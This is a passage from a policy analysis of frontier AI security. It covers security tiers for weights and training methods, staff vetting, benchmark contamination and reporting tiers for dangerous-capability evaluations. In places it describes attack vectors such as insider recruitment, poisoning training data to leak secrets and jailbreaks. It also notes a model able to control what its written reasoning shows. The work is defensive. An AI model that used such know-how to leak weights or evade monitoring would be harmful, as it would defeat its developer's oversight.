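The two studies divided up some attacks differently, so a higher count doesn't mean a greater danger. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe 38 of their vectors as inherited, but the lists don't match one for one. For example, they dropped password cracking from the list and added leaks through AI coding assistants.

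The six vectors they call new are more informative. Two involve surveillance, from outside or inside the premises. Attackers can also look over an employee's shoulder, draw a secret out in conversation, learn it from a former employee, or plant training data that makes a model leak information it holds. Almost none of these methods would help them move terabytes of weights.

The specialists thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, because all of these depend on the defender's mistakes. Internal AI tools create another weakness, because a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may show an engineer material that the engineer has no permission to see. Restricting staff access therefore leaves a large gap if the developer doesn't also restrict the assistants they use.

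### Five levels for methods

The levels for algorithmic insights, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to the same five attackers. They add to weight security, so a developer must first protect the underlying models to a suitable level. The RAND team uses Dr Chen, the fictional researcher who asked about a secret training recipe, as an example for all five levels.

| Level | Main additions | How Dr Chen gets her answer |
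|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | A few extras, such as monitoring of key computers | She reads the full recipe in a repository open to every employee |
| ISL2 | Need-to-know sharing, security training, exit procedures | She asks her manager, and the other team's lead sends a summary |
| ISL3 | Formal labels, named compartments, staff screening, no personal devices | She gets a sanitised summary through a logged channel, and the unusual transfer triggers an alert |
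| ISL4 | Separate encryption for each compartment, isolated networks, travel rules | Two people approve the summary, and her copy carries a unique marker |
| ISL5 | Separate staff, facilities and suppliers for the top compartments, no remote work | She applies through an office without knowing who works on the recipe, and two people deliver the answer on removable media |

Formal data classification, with labels such as "internal", "restricted" and "highly restricted", starts at ISL3, the first level designed to protect against insiders. At ISL2, managers decide who needs access to what. This works tolerably well against an outsider with a stolen account, who sees only what colleagues have shared with the account's owner. It is much less effective against an employee recruited by a rival, who can ask colleagues for more.

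At ISL3, computers also do much of the enforcement, and they need labels to do it. Files carry tags for their sensitivity, compartment and handling rules, so the system can refuse to copy a tagged file to an unapproved folder. People use the same labels to decide who must approve access and which extra safeguards apply. A company that writes "restricted" on its documents but leaves the files open to everyone has not reached ISL3. A company that aims only for ISL2 may not need formal tiers for its methods.

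A developer can't keep all its methods in one secure place, so its main protection is to divide them into compartments. It might separate new architectures from data processing, or general techniques from those specific to dangerous capabilities. If an attacker needs secrets from five compartments and has an independent one-in-five chance of recruiting a suitable employee in each, the chance of succeeding in all five is 0.2⁵, or about one in three thousand.

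Real laboratories would seldom get the full benefit of compartmentalization. Research leaders often need to combine ideas from several areas, so an adversary who recruited one of them could gain access to every compartment at once. To prevent this, ISL5 bars staff in the most sensitive compartments from working in any other, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues admit is particularly hard for AI research. A single compartment may also hold an idea valuable enough to justify the adversary's whole operation.

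The experts broadly agreed on the first two levels, the danger from insiders and the need for compartments. They split over physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms. Some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that these were worth the money, while most from the intelligence world thought them essential against states. Advocates of strong security accepted that it would greatly reduce productivity, and the sceptics mostly accepted that the threat was real, so the remaining disagreement was over whether protecting a particular insight was worth the disruption. At ISL5, that disruption could include housing researchers on site. Very few training methods seem likely to justify that, especially if a rival might discover them independently within the year.

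### Weight enclaves and graded staff

In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues in the SL5 Task Force published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of what SL5 would require in practice. The task force is a non-profit effort that brings together security staff from AI developers, former officials and data-centre companies. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so, so the draft concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The Institute for Security and Technology, which houses the task force, thinks that on the current path AI will probably be able to automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

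The proposed design has an inner and an outer zone. The inner zone consists of *weight enclaves*, isolated networks that hold the protected models and every system that needs direct access to their weights, including those for training, running and examining the models. Only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed can run there, so engineers can't write and try out programs inside an enclave. Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues leave the cap to each developer, who would set it according to the size of its models and the attackers it expects. They acknowledge that the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that legitimately need to leave.

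Each enclave must fit within one facility, and no network may connect it directly to another. Anything too large for the capped link has to travel on encrypted physical media. These restrictions could prevent developers from training one model across several sites, or force them to do it very differently, perhaps by carrying updates between sites once a day.

The wider SL5 network surrounds the enclaves. It has no connection to the outside world but can link several sites through encrypted lines. Researchers do most of their experimental work there, and AI models write and run research code in confined environments. The draft suggests that a protected model could save bandwidth by sending out a high-level plan for an experiment and leaving less capable models in the wider network to carry it out. Such a plan may itself be a valuable algorithmic insight. The enclave's bandwidth cap protects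 the weights but not the methods, which depend on the outer boundary and the people inside it for protection.

Staff posts are graded from SenL-1, for ordinary corporate access, to SenL-5, for custodians of the weights. SenL is short for "sensitivity level", but the scale grades people's access and is unrelated to the labels on artifacts. Everyone fills in a private version of the background questionnaire that the US government uses for security clearances. At SenL-3, employees must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. From SenL-4, investigators interview employees and their referees, and employees must give notice of travel. Staff are rescreened every eighteen months at SenL-1 and every thirteen months at SenL-5. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the secure areas unescorted, and two authorised people must always be present.

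Thiergart and colleagues consider this vetting the closest private companies can come to a government clearance system, and they leave open whether it is good enough for SL5. Employers can use only sources lawfully available to them, and the draft lists the monitoring of staff in California and Illinois as another unresolved problem. Private vetting alone looks too weak against an attacker at this level, who can spend years placing someone in a company.

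The government may soon help AI companies vet their staff. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, which could include help with vetting. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme that would include personnel security.

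Help of this kind could have other drawbacks. At ISL5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would limit some insights to people cleared by a single country, with no routine sharing with foreign staff. Many AI laboratories would then lose access to some of their own researchers' expertise. Clearances do not guarantee security. RAND noted in 2024 that several American intelligence agencies had suffered severe breaches. Even with government vetting, a developer would need compartments and the two-person rule.

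### What four developers have promised

RAND wrote its scale partly for the safety policies that AI companies were adopting, which promised stronger security for riskier models but gave few concrete measures. Of these companies, Google DeepMind used the scale most directly. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 recommended security roughly in line with SL2 for models that reached its thresholds for weapons or cyber risk, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it.

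Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, required the company to protect the weights of its riskier models against most thieves, including organised criminals. The standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. Anthropic applied it to Claude Opus 4 the same month, with measures that included limits on outbound bandwidth. Anthropic has since replaced version 2.2, so the exclusions show only what it was promising in 2025.

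OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required safeguards, including security controls, before the company deployed a model with "high" capability. A model with "critical" capability also needed them during development. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 called for limiting access to a high-risk model to a core research team. For a critical-risk model, it called for Meta to stop development and limit access to a few experts, with protection against theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable.

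None of these 2025 policies set out comparable tiers for training methods. Read strictly, they would have let a developer leave a recipe like the one Dr Chen asked about in an open chat channel without breaking its promises about weights.

The four companies differed more in how they treated internal models. Anthropic required weight security once a model had the relevant capabilities, whether or not customers could use it. OpenAI's framework covered significant AI agents even if only its own staff used them. In September 2025 Google extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reached its AI-research thresholds. Meta restricted access to models that it was holding back because of the risk.

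A model that never reaches customers needs weight security at least as strong as one that does. It may be the developer's most capable model, and anyone who steals the weights can ignore the developer's restrictions on its use. Thiergart and colleagues designed their standard mainly for a developer whose models do much of its research, and they expect the value of those models to come increasingly from internal work. Such models are easier to isolate because they don't have to serve the public. But their outputs may contain many new training methods, so the developer needs to protect those outputs as well as the weights.

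### Should weights and methods have different tiers?

An artifact's tier depends on the harm that disclosing it would do, so weights and methods each belong in several tiers. Weights that a developer has already published need no secrecy, while an inexpensive technique that brings out dangerous abilities in public models could do more damage than the weights of an ordinary chatbot. The simplest policy, putting all weights in the top tier and all methods one tier lower, would ignore these differences. The capped link can hold back weights for months but does nothing to stop a short note describing a method. This is a reason to handle the two differently, but it doesn't determine their tiers.

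Keeping a method secret gives a developer a lead only until somebody else finds it. Suppose a compartment slows 200 researchers by 5 per cent, so that ten researcher-years are lost annually. If rivals will work out the method within three months, the developer loses two and a half researcher-years in exchange for its lead. Leaving the compartment in place for the rest of the year loses another seven and a half and gains nothing. Weights also lose their value when better models appear, but guarding them inconveniences far fewer people.

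A developer can't set the tiers for weights and training methods independently, because weights can reveal some of the methods used to train them. If a method is "highly restricted" but the weights that reveal it are only "restricted", a thief will target the weights. Weights should therefore carry at least the tier of the most sensitive method that someone could recover from them. A method can have a lower tier than the weights, because stealing it doesn't give a thief the model.

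It is better to use a single set of tiers with separate handling rules for weights and training methods. In each tier, the rules for weights would limit the number of copies, the software that can access them and the rate at which data can leave. The rules for methods would specify a compartment, its readers, who may prepare a summary for outsiders, and a review date based on how soon a rival might catch up. Very few people should ever handle raw weights, so nearly all staff would need to learn only the rules for methods.

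## Test sets and training data

A developer may restrict a dataset for any of three reasons. The contents may be dangerous, as with measurements showing which mutations help a virus spread. Publication may spoil the dataset as a test of future models. Or the dataset may contain private or licensed material, such as patients' records or a publisher's books. Each reason calls for a different tier and end date for the restriction.

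| Reason | Who could be harmed | Tier it implies | Whom to keep out | When the label can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous content | The public | Top, for the worst material | Anyone without a vetted need | When the content adds nothing to what is already public |
| Spoiling a test | People who rely on the scores | Middle | The open web and anyone who trains models | When the owner retires the test |
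| Private or licensed material | The people described, or the rights holder | Whatever the law or contract demands | Anyone the consent or licence does not cover | When the consent or licence allows |

Giving all employees access works for many company papers but works poorly for a test set, because the employees who build training data are the people most able to spoil it. It also helps to state on the label why access is restricted. For example, a test that contains patients' records still needs to be kept private after it is retired, even though it no longer needs to be kept out of training data.

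Health researchers have the most experience with private data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) describes *trusted research environments* such as England's OpenSAFELY, where approved researchers send in code to run on the data and get back only checked results. The data may be recoverable from a model trained in such an environment, so the model's weights may need the same label as the data. Scientists who request genetic data from the US National Institutes of Health sometimes wait months for an access committee's decision, and they have little chance of appealing a refusal.

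### How a published test loses its value

A developer that gathers billions of web pages can accidentally train on a published test, which can raise its model's score substantially. If a model can solve 60 per cent of a test's questions without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to half the test, it will score about 80 per cent. A rival that filtered its training data more carefully will look worse by comparison than it is.

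Contamination of training data probably compromises tests with short answers first. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that longer solutions are exponentially harder to memorise, whereas the answer to a multiple-choice question is only a few characters long. But models can memorise long answers too. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a public test in which models repair real software. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that, for some tasks, every frontier model the company tested could reproduce either the original human repair or exact details of the problem.

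*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) measured the problem in four *base models*, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. The researchers showed each model a few solved examples and a test question, let it keep writing after it had answered, and searched the extra text for other questions from the same test. A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any answer options and the reference answer exactly, ignoring capitalization and spacing. None of that text was in the prompt, so the model had almost certainly trained on it.

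| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), share leaked | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (science), share leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic), share leaked | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| Average score on 20 tests | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| Average with leaked questions marked wrong | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

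Baidu's ERNIE model drops from first place to last. In one run it reproduced four consecutive HumanEval problems, including the original's misspelling of "example".

The adjusted averages are too harsh in one respect, since ERNIE could presumably have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them. They are too lenient in another, because a model may have memorised a question without reciting it, so a zero in the table does not prove that none of the test leaked. The method can also raise false alarms. Between 12 and 15 per cent of WinoGrande appeared to have leaked to all four models, but its questions come in near-identical pairs, and a model can produce one from the other.

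The same researchers looked for leaked grading rules in Terminal-Bench, which sets tasks for AI agents and checks their work with tests the agents can't see. By an automatic judge's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that weren't in its instructions on 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor did so on one. The researchers separately asked K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for writing a harmony in the style of Bach. Its list included the four vocal ranges that the hidden test would check, which the instructions never mentioned. This is weaker evidence than a copied typo because vocal ranges are textbook knowledge, but the findings are still a reason to give grading instructions the same tier as the questions.

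### Three remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to hold the questions out, meaning never to publish them, but then outsiders can't check them or repeat the test.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five ways in which a model can get a score that overstates its ability, and holding questions out blocks only the first, training on the questions themselves. A model may also have trained on the published case reports used to write a private genetics test, or on news of a discovery that the test asks it to predict. It may have trained on so many similar puzzles that it recognises the pattern without doing the intended reasoning. Or it may find the answers during the test by searching the web or looking through files left on the test machine. Only the people running the test can rule this out, so Angulo and colleagues want evaluators to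 report their precautions alongside each score.

A *canary string* is a unique run of characters that the owner of a public test puts in every copy, so that developers can find pages containing it and leave them out of training. The makers of BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests, popularised the idea. Outsiders can still check the test because it stays public, but the method works only if developers cooperate. According to *Reasons to care about canary strings*, GPT-4 and two older Claude models could reproduce the BIG-bench string, and so could the later Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Google does not filter on the string and searches for the test questions instead. Reproducing the string is only weak evidence of cheating, since blog posts about testing contain it too. A canary cannot protect dangerous or private material, because anyone can still read the test.

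An owner can also share the questions under an agreement. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) list safeguards for outside evaluators that would also suit a shared test: non-disclosure agreements, accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what the job requires, and logs of who opened which file. They warn that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Sharing allows real checking, but only by people the owner has chosen, and a classified government benchmark narrows that group further.

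Evaluators already work under similar agreements. The biosecurity group SecureBio received early access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a score of about 61 per cent on its Virology Capabilities Test, against 21.6 per cent for human experts. The score excludes questions the model refused to answer, so it measures what the model knows, not what an ordinary customer could get from it. Readers can use the score to compare the model with experts and earlier models, but not to check the questions.

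### Biosecurity Data Levels

Biology has the most developed scheme for sorting datasets by danger. In February 2026 Bloomfield and colleagues proposed five *Biosecurity Data Levels* (BDLs), based on what an AI model could learn from the data. The name echoes laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales don't correspond.

| Level | What it would cover | Main access rule |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All other biological data, the vast majority | No restriction |
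| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses with pandemic potential in animals jump between species, survive outside a host or escape diagnosis | Verified identity and hardware keys |
| BDL-3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause severe disease, or evade immunity and treatment | Approval of each use, inside a trusted research environment |
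| BDL-4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that spread better, do more harm or evade immunity better than known natural strains | Screening in advance, plus the strictest controls |

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) sets out proposed rules that would apply only to newly created data, in both private and publicly funded laboratories. Researchers would choose a level before collecting any data, and a committee would review the choice by a guaranteed deadline. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the detailed definitions, and researchers could appeal to a neutral body.

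The five-level framework has less formal backing than some coverage implied. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed a framework for governing such data, but Bloomfield and colleagues describe the researchers as endorsing data controls, which is support for the principle rather than the five levels.

Open-science critics object first to the breadth of such controls. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) concluded that keeping large amounts of data out of AI training would probably hinder research and was impractical because models depend on the data. Supporters answer that they want to restrict very little, about 1 per cent of data according to the notes to Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, an interview with the senior author Jassi Pannu. That answer is convincing for BDL-3 and BDL-4 but less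 so for BDL-1, which as drafted could cover every new sequence from a virus that infects an animal or a plant.

Timing is a more serious difficulty. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, but someone has to decide that there is one. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) reviews the early weeks of 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January, and vaccine designers were using data on how it binds to human cells before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that data might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4, and an expert panel would have had to release it before anyone knew how far the virus would spread. Restrictions could instead lapse automatically when health authorities report a new human pathogen, and the panel would have to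 act only to restore them. This would speed up vaccine work, but it would also release some of the most dangerous data without review.

*The time window before biological AI spreads* points out that when a dataset is proprietary or state-controlled, outsiders can't easily work out what a model trained on it might be able to do.

The levels also rest on the assumption, which could be wrong, that models will learn little about a virus's behaviour from sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore put the tightest controls on data that links a virus's genes to its behaviour, but they acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences. If that approach keeps improving, BDL-1 data will need more protection than the scheme gives it.

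### Removing dangerous data from training

A developer can also leave hazardous material out of its own training data. The developers of the biological models Evo 2 and ESM3 left out viral data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well such filtering works and how easily someone could undo it. The team, which included staff of the UK AI Security Institute, trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on protein sequences. They trained some models on the full data and others on data that excluded either all viral proteins or only those from narrower groups, such as viruses that infect humans.

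One test measured how well a model's ranking of mutations by their effect on a protein matched laboratory results, with a perfect ranking scoring 1. For the largest model, removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the average score by 0.124 across 31 experiments on viral proteins and left results for other proteins about the same. The effect of filtering also grew with model size. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99 per cent as much on other proteins.

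The drop varied widely around this average. The score fell by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. So a developer that had filtered out every virus would be wrong to assume that its model had become much worse at all the dangerous ones.

Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models further on the missing proteins. In the most expensive case, full recovery took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, at a cost of $47 to $79. They estimate that undoing a similar filter on a language model with 6.9 billion parameters would also cost less than $100. Both figures apply only if the attacker already has suitable data.

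That assumption is the best argument for controlling data, since a filter that costs $79 to undo gives real protection only if the missing material is hard to get. But the proposed levels could do little about material already in circulation. The viral proteins in this experiment came from a public database, and Bloomfield and colleagues would not restrict existing data. Their scheme makes most sense for detailed measurements that nobody has made yet.

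When a developer filters out training data it considers too dangerous for its model, the removed material also needs a sensitivity tier. That material is more useful to an attacker when collected in one place than when scattered through a huge training set. The developer should delete it or put it in the top tier, and should also protect any detailed list of what the filter removed.

### A virology test in three parts

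Suppose an evaluator writes a virology test of 300 questions. It replaces any that use material it has no right to share, then asks virologists to flag questions whose text or answers could help someone make a virus more dangerous. They flag 54, which the evaluator keeps out of the public sample. It otherwise divides the questions at random.

| Part | Harmless questions | Hazardous questions | Total |
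|---|---|---|---|
| Public sample | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Shared with vetted evaluators | 136 | 34 | 170 |
| Held by one custodian | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The public sample needs no tier. The shared part goes in a restricted tier, under an agreement, and the custodian's part goes in the top tier, with access limited to one organisation. Hazardous questions make up a fifth of each of these two parts, so a model that has seen neither should score about the same on both.

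Members of the public can judge the style and difficulty of 30 sample questions, check the answers, and try the questions on any model they can use. That is more than the one redacted example that the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) calls for. But a score of 60 per cent on 30 questions has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way, and the sample contains nothing hazardous, so the public has to trust the evaluators about everything else.

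Vetted evaluators can read 200 questions, correct the answer key and repeat the developer's measurements. The margin shrinks to about 7 points on their 170 restricted questions. They can't easily tell whether one of them has leaked the questions.

The custodian can look for such a leak by comparing a model's scores on the two restricted parts. A model that can solve 60 per cent of the questions without memorisation, but has memorised all 170 shared questions, will score close to 100 per cent on those and about 60 per cent on the custodian's. Small leaks are harder to detect because chance alone can produce a gap of up to about 12 points, the same gap that would result from memorising 51 of the shared questions. A leak of fewer than 51 questions would probably go unnoticed.

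The company under test can check the public sample and see its own scores. If it thinks a restricted question is unfair, it has to ask a vetted evaluator to review it.

Nobody in this arrangement checks the custodian, but it can make later checking possible by publishing a cryptographic hash of the file that holds its 80 harmless questions. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. When the custodian releases the questions, anyone can confirm that they match the original file and look for bad ones.

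The custodian also has to send its questions to the model. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer, which has the most to gain from seeing the questions, could record all 100 the first time. The custodian therefore needs either an isolated copy of the model or a binding promise that the developer will not store the questions or train on them.

When the evaluator retires the test, it can publish the remaining 216 harmless questions so that outsiders can check most of the old scores. The 54 hazardous questions keep their labels, because retiring the test does not make them safer.

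## Evaluation results and other safety findings

A developer that keeps its virology questions private still has to decide what to do with the results. Different people may need different information, such as the score, the methods testers used to get the model's best performance, or the answers that alarmed the virologists. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, proposed an approach in March 2025. It covers only biological safety evaluations, but much of it would also apply to other safety findings.

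### The Forum's three reporting tiers

The Forum assigns a tier to each part of an evaluation, so a single study can produce a public report, a fuller version for trusted readers and a private file.

| Tier | Readers | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| 1: public | Anyone | Research question, scientific field, type of test, participants' expertise, models tested\*, example tasks\*, method of analysis\*, main findings\*, methods and results for public benchmarks, limitations |
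| 2: trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors | Full threat models\*, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results\*, ways the testers enhanced the model\* |
| 3: private | People responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the developer and sometimes an agency | Specific weaknesses\*, data used to improve the model's performance on the test, private datasets |

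A threat model describes who might cause harm and by what steps. An asterisk marks an item whose tier may depend on the result.

The tiers are precautionary by default, so evaluators should share information more widely only when they are highly confident that doing so won't help someone cause harm or draw attention to a danger. In doubtful cases, American classification rules instead favour leaving information unclassified. If "highly confident" means 95 per cent sure, evaluators will withhold anything with more than a one-in-twenty chance of doing serious harm. By the cut-off formula for labels, that makes sense only if the harm would be at least 19 times the loss from withholding. The harm from a method for making a pandemic virus could far exceed that threshold, but the harm from a chart of average scores probably wouldn't reach it.

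Eight of the eighteen items carry an asterisk. For example, evaluators would normally name the model they tested, but the Forum advises against this if the results reveal an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. It also advises naming any model that is already public, so that outside security experts can help. The two recommendations conflict when a public model has such a weakness, which is when evaluators most need guidance.

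Details of a weakness can leave the private tier once the developer has fixed it or after a set time (the Forum suggests 12 months as an example). Before then, evaluators can tell a trusted network that the weakness exists if they don't identify the model or the method.

The Forum's experts disagreed about *elicitation*, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can, such as by giving it tools or training it further. Many wanted evaluators to publish their elicitation methods, but others feared that this would help people misuse models. The Forum put the methods in the second tier because the experts reached no consensus. As a compromise, it suggests that evaluators could publish their general approach or the number of hours they spent on elicitation.

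Advocates of publication have a good point, because a low score means little if the testers barely tried. Some developers already disclose more than the Forum recommends. According to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, Anthropic described the tools its testers used in its report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and said they had tested versions of the model trained to be helpful without the usual refusals.

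The Frontier Model Forum promised regular reviews, but its *Publications* page listed no revised version as of September 2026. The Forum has written more about how its trusted network operates, which is important for the second tier.

### More evidence for good news than for bad

Some of the experts wanted more openness about every part of an evaluation when a developer claims that its model *lacks* a dangerous capability. If the model can't help someone make a weapon, describing the test reveals little harmful information, and outsiders need the details to check a claim that others will rely on. When a model crosses a danger threshold, the Forum says researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only general facts such as the overall risk level.

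Each half of this advice is reasonable, but together they give the public the most evidence when the results are reassuring. They can also make a short report a sign of danger. Suppose that 20 models in 100 have a dangerous capability, and that developers publish full details for 90 per cent of the safe models but only 10 per cent of the dangerous ones. Of the 26 short reports, 18 will be about dangerous models. Anyone who sees a short report, including someone looking for a model to misuse, can therefore conclude that the model is probably dangerous.

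If developers also wrote short reports for half the safe models, out of haste or commercial caution, only 18 of 58 short reports would be about dangerous models. Such careless reporting would make the dangerous models harder to identify, but it would also leave everyone less informed. A better remedy is to decide before testing which facts to publish regardless of the result. If those facts always include the overall risk level, the length of a report reveals little more.

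When a developer says nothing about dangerous-capability tests, it may be hiding a dangerous result, or it may not have run the tests. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had disclosed about such tests. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described tests of whether their models could do AI research. DeepSeek and Alibaba mentioned no tests in any of the four areas covered.

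Silence from a company that usually publishes is more informative, but still ambiguous. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a safety report, despite having promised governments that it would disclose its models' capabilities and limitations. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the model had been tested before release. Google published a report weeks later, which an AI governance expert called "meagre" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). According to the Future of Life Institute's later summary of Google's documentation, the model was below the early-warning threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but had crossed the one for help with cyberattacks. Readers who had taken the initial silence as either reassuring or alarming would have been partly wrong.

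The omission of a detail from a report is also weak evidence that publishing it would be dangerous. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that each contained useful details that the other two lacked. If one developer can safely publish a kind of detail, others probably omit it out of habit.

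A developer may have no result to publish because the test doesn't exist yet. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be unusually good at controlling what its written reasoning shows. Nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures it came later. A developer can make missing results easier to interpret by listing the tests it ran, the tests it skipped and the results it is withholding, even if it doesn't disclose those results.

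### Four kinds of finding

The Forum's tiers classify the parts of a study, but a developer also needs to consider the type of finding. The same report may contain a prompt that defeats a safeguard and evidence that a model deceives people, and different people need to act on each.

| Finding | Who can act on it | Can anyone fix it? | Whom does publication help more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitable weakness | The developer, and others whose models share it | Often, if the developer runs the model on its own servers | Attackers before a fix, defenders afterwards |
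| Dangerous capability | The developer, governments, defenders in the field concerned | Seldom directly, but safeguards and limits on access help | Defenders if it covers the level of risk, attackers if it covers the steps |
| Evidence of misalignment | The developer, other developers, customers, researchers | Sometimes, often without certainty about the cause | Usually defenders |
| Evidence of faster AI research | The developer's leaders, governments, other developers | It isn't a fault, so people can only respond to it | The public if it covers the pace, rivals if it covers the methods |

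**Exploitable weaknesses** have the most settled procedure, which comes from software security. In *coordinated disclosure*, the finder reports a flaw privately to whoever can fix it, and the two agree on a publication date. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the supplier 90 days. The deadline gives the supplier time to fix the flaw but prevents it from delaying publication indefinitely.

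Delaying disclosure becomes less useful over time, because somebody else may find the same flaw. If an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of discovering it independently each week, the chance that this has happened is about 11 per cent after twelve weeks and 41 per cent after a year. A year of secrecy may therefore leave customers unaware of a weakness that attackers already know about.

Language models complicate the procedure. A *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, may work on several companies' models, so the finder may have to notify all of them. A slightly different wording may still work after a company blocks one. If people can download the weights, no fix will reach every copy, so the weakness will remain when the Forum's suggested 12 months end. In that case, an evaluator can warn the model's users and describe safeguards they could add, while withholding the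 working prompt for as long as it remains unusually helpful to an attacker.

**Dangerous capabilities** are harder to fix because the knowledge that makes a model dangerous often makes it useful too. Defenders need to know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. A hospital can prepare for more convincing phishing emails without seeing examples, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can tighten their screening without reading a complete plan for evading it. This is a good reason to publish the level of risk and keep the full threat model for vetted readers, provided someone can reach those readers.

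### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two groups of virologists faced this problem without such a channel. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had each altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. The teams submitted their results to *Science* and *Nature*.

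In December 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government on research that someone could misuse, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. Health officials and scientists with a legitimate need would get the full papers separately. The journals were willing to consider this if the government could show how separate access would work.

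Nobody had a system for sharing the papers with only selected readers. Someone would have had to choose those readers in many countries, including those where the virus was circulating, and decide what they could do with the papers and who would be responsible for a leak. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva concluded that nobody could solve these problems quickly, and favoured full publication after a delay. In March the American board examined revised papers and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

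The lack of a channel was one reason for the reversal. The revised papers also explained the work more clearly, and the board heard more about how the findings might help people watch for dangerous mutations in the wild. But the original proposal, redaction with access for vetted readers, was no longer practical. A developer that uses a "trusted network" label therefore needs to choose the readers, agree the terms and set up a secure way to send the file before it finds anything alarming.

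AI companies now have part of such a channel. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes an agreement that the Forum's members signed in March 2025. Under it, Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about vulnerabilities, threats to their models and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information for nine safety or security purposes, such as improving safeguards or designing evaluations. The Forum also had to set up legal arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, a kind of preparation the virologists lacked.

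The pilot has involved only the six companies, so the network is still much narrower than the second tier, which also includes agencies and trusted researchers. A finding about a virus could therefore reach five competitors through the network without reaching any public health laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum plans to add other developers and explore sharing with governments, and its *Progress Update* also describes plans to share material too hazardous to publish.

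It is hard to judge how well the arrangement works. The Frontier Model Forum reports concrete safety improvements in the first year but describes none of them, and the Future of Life Institute found the details of implementation and use unclear.

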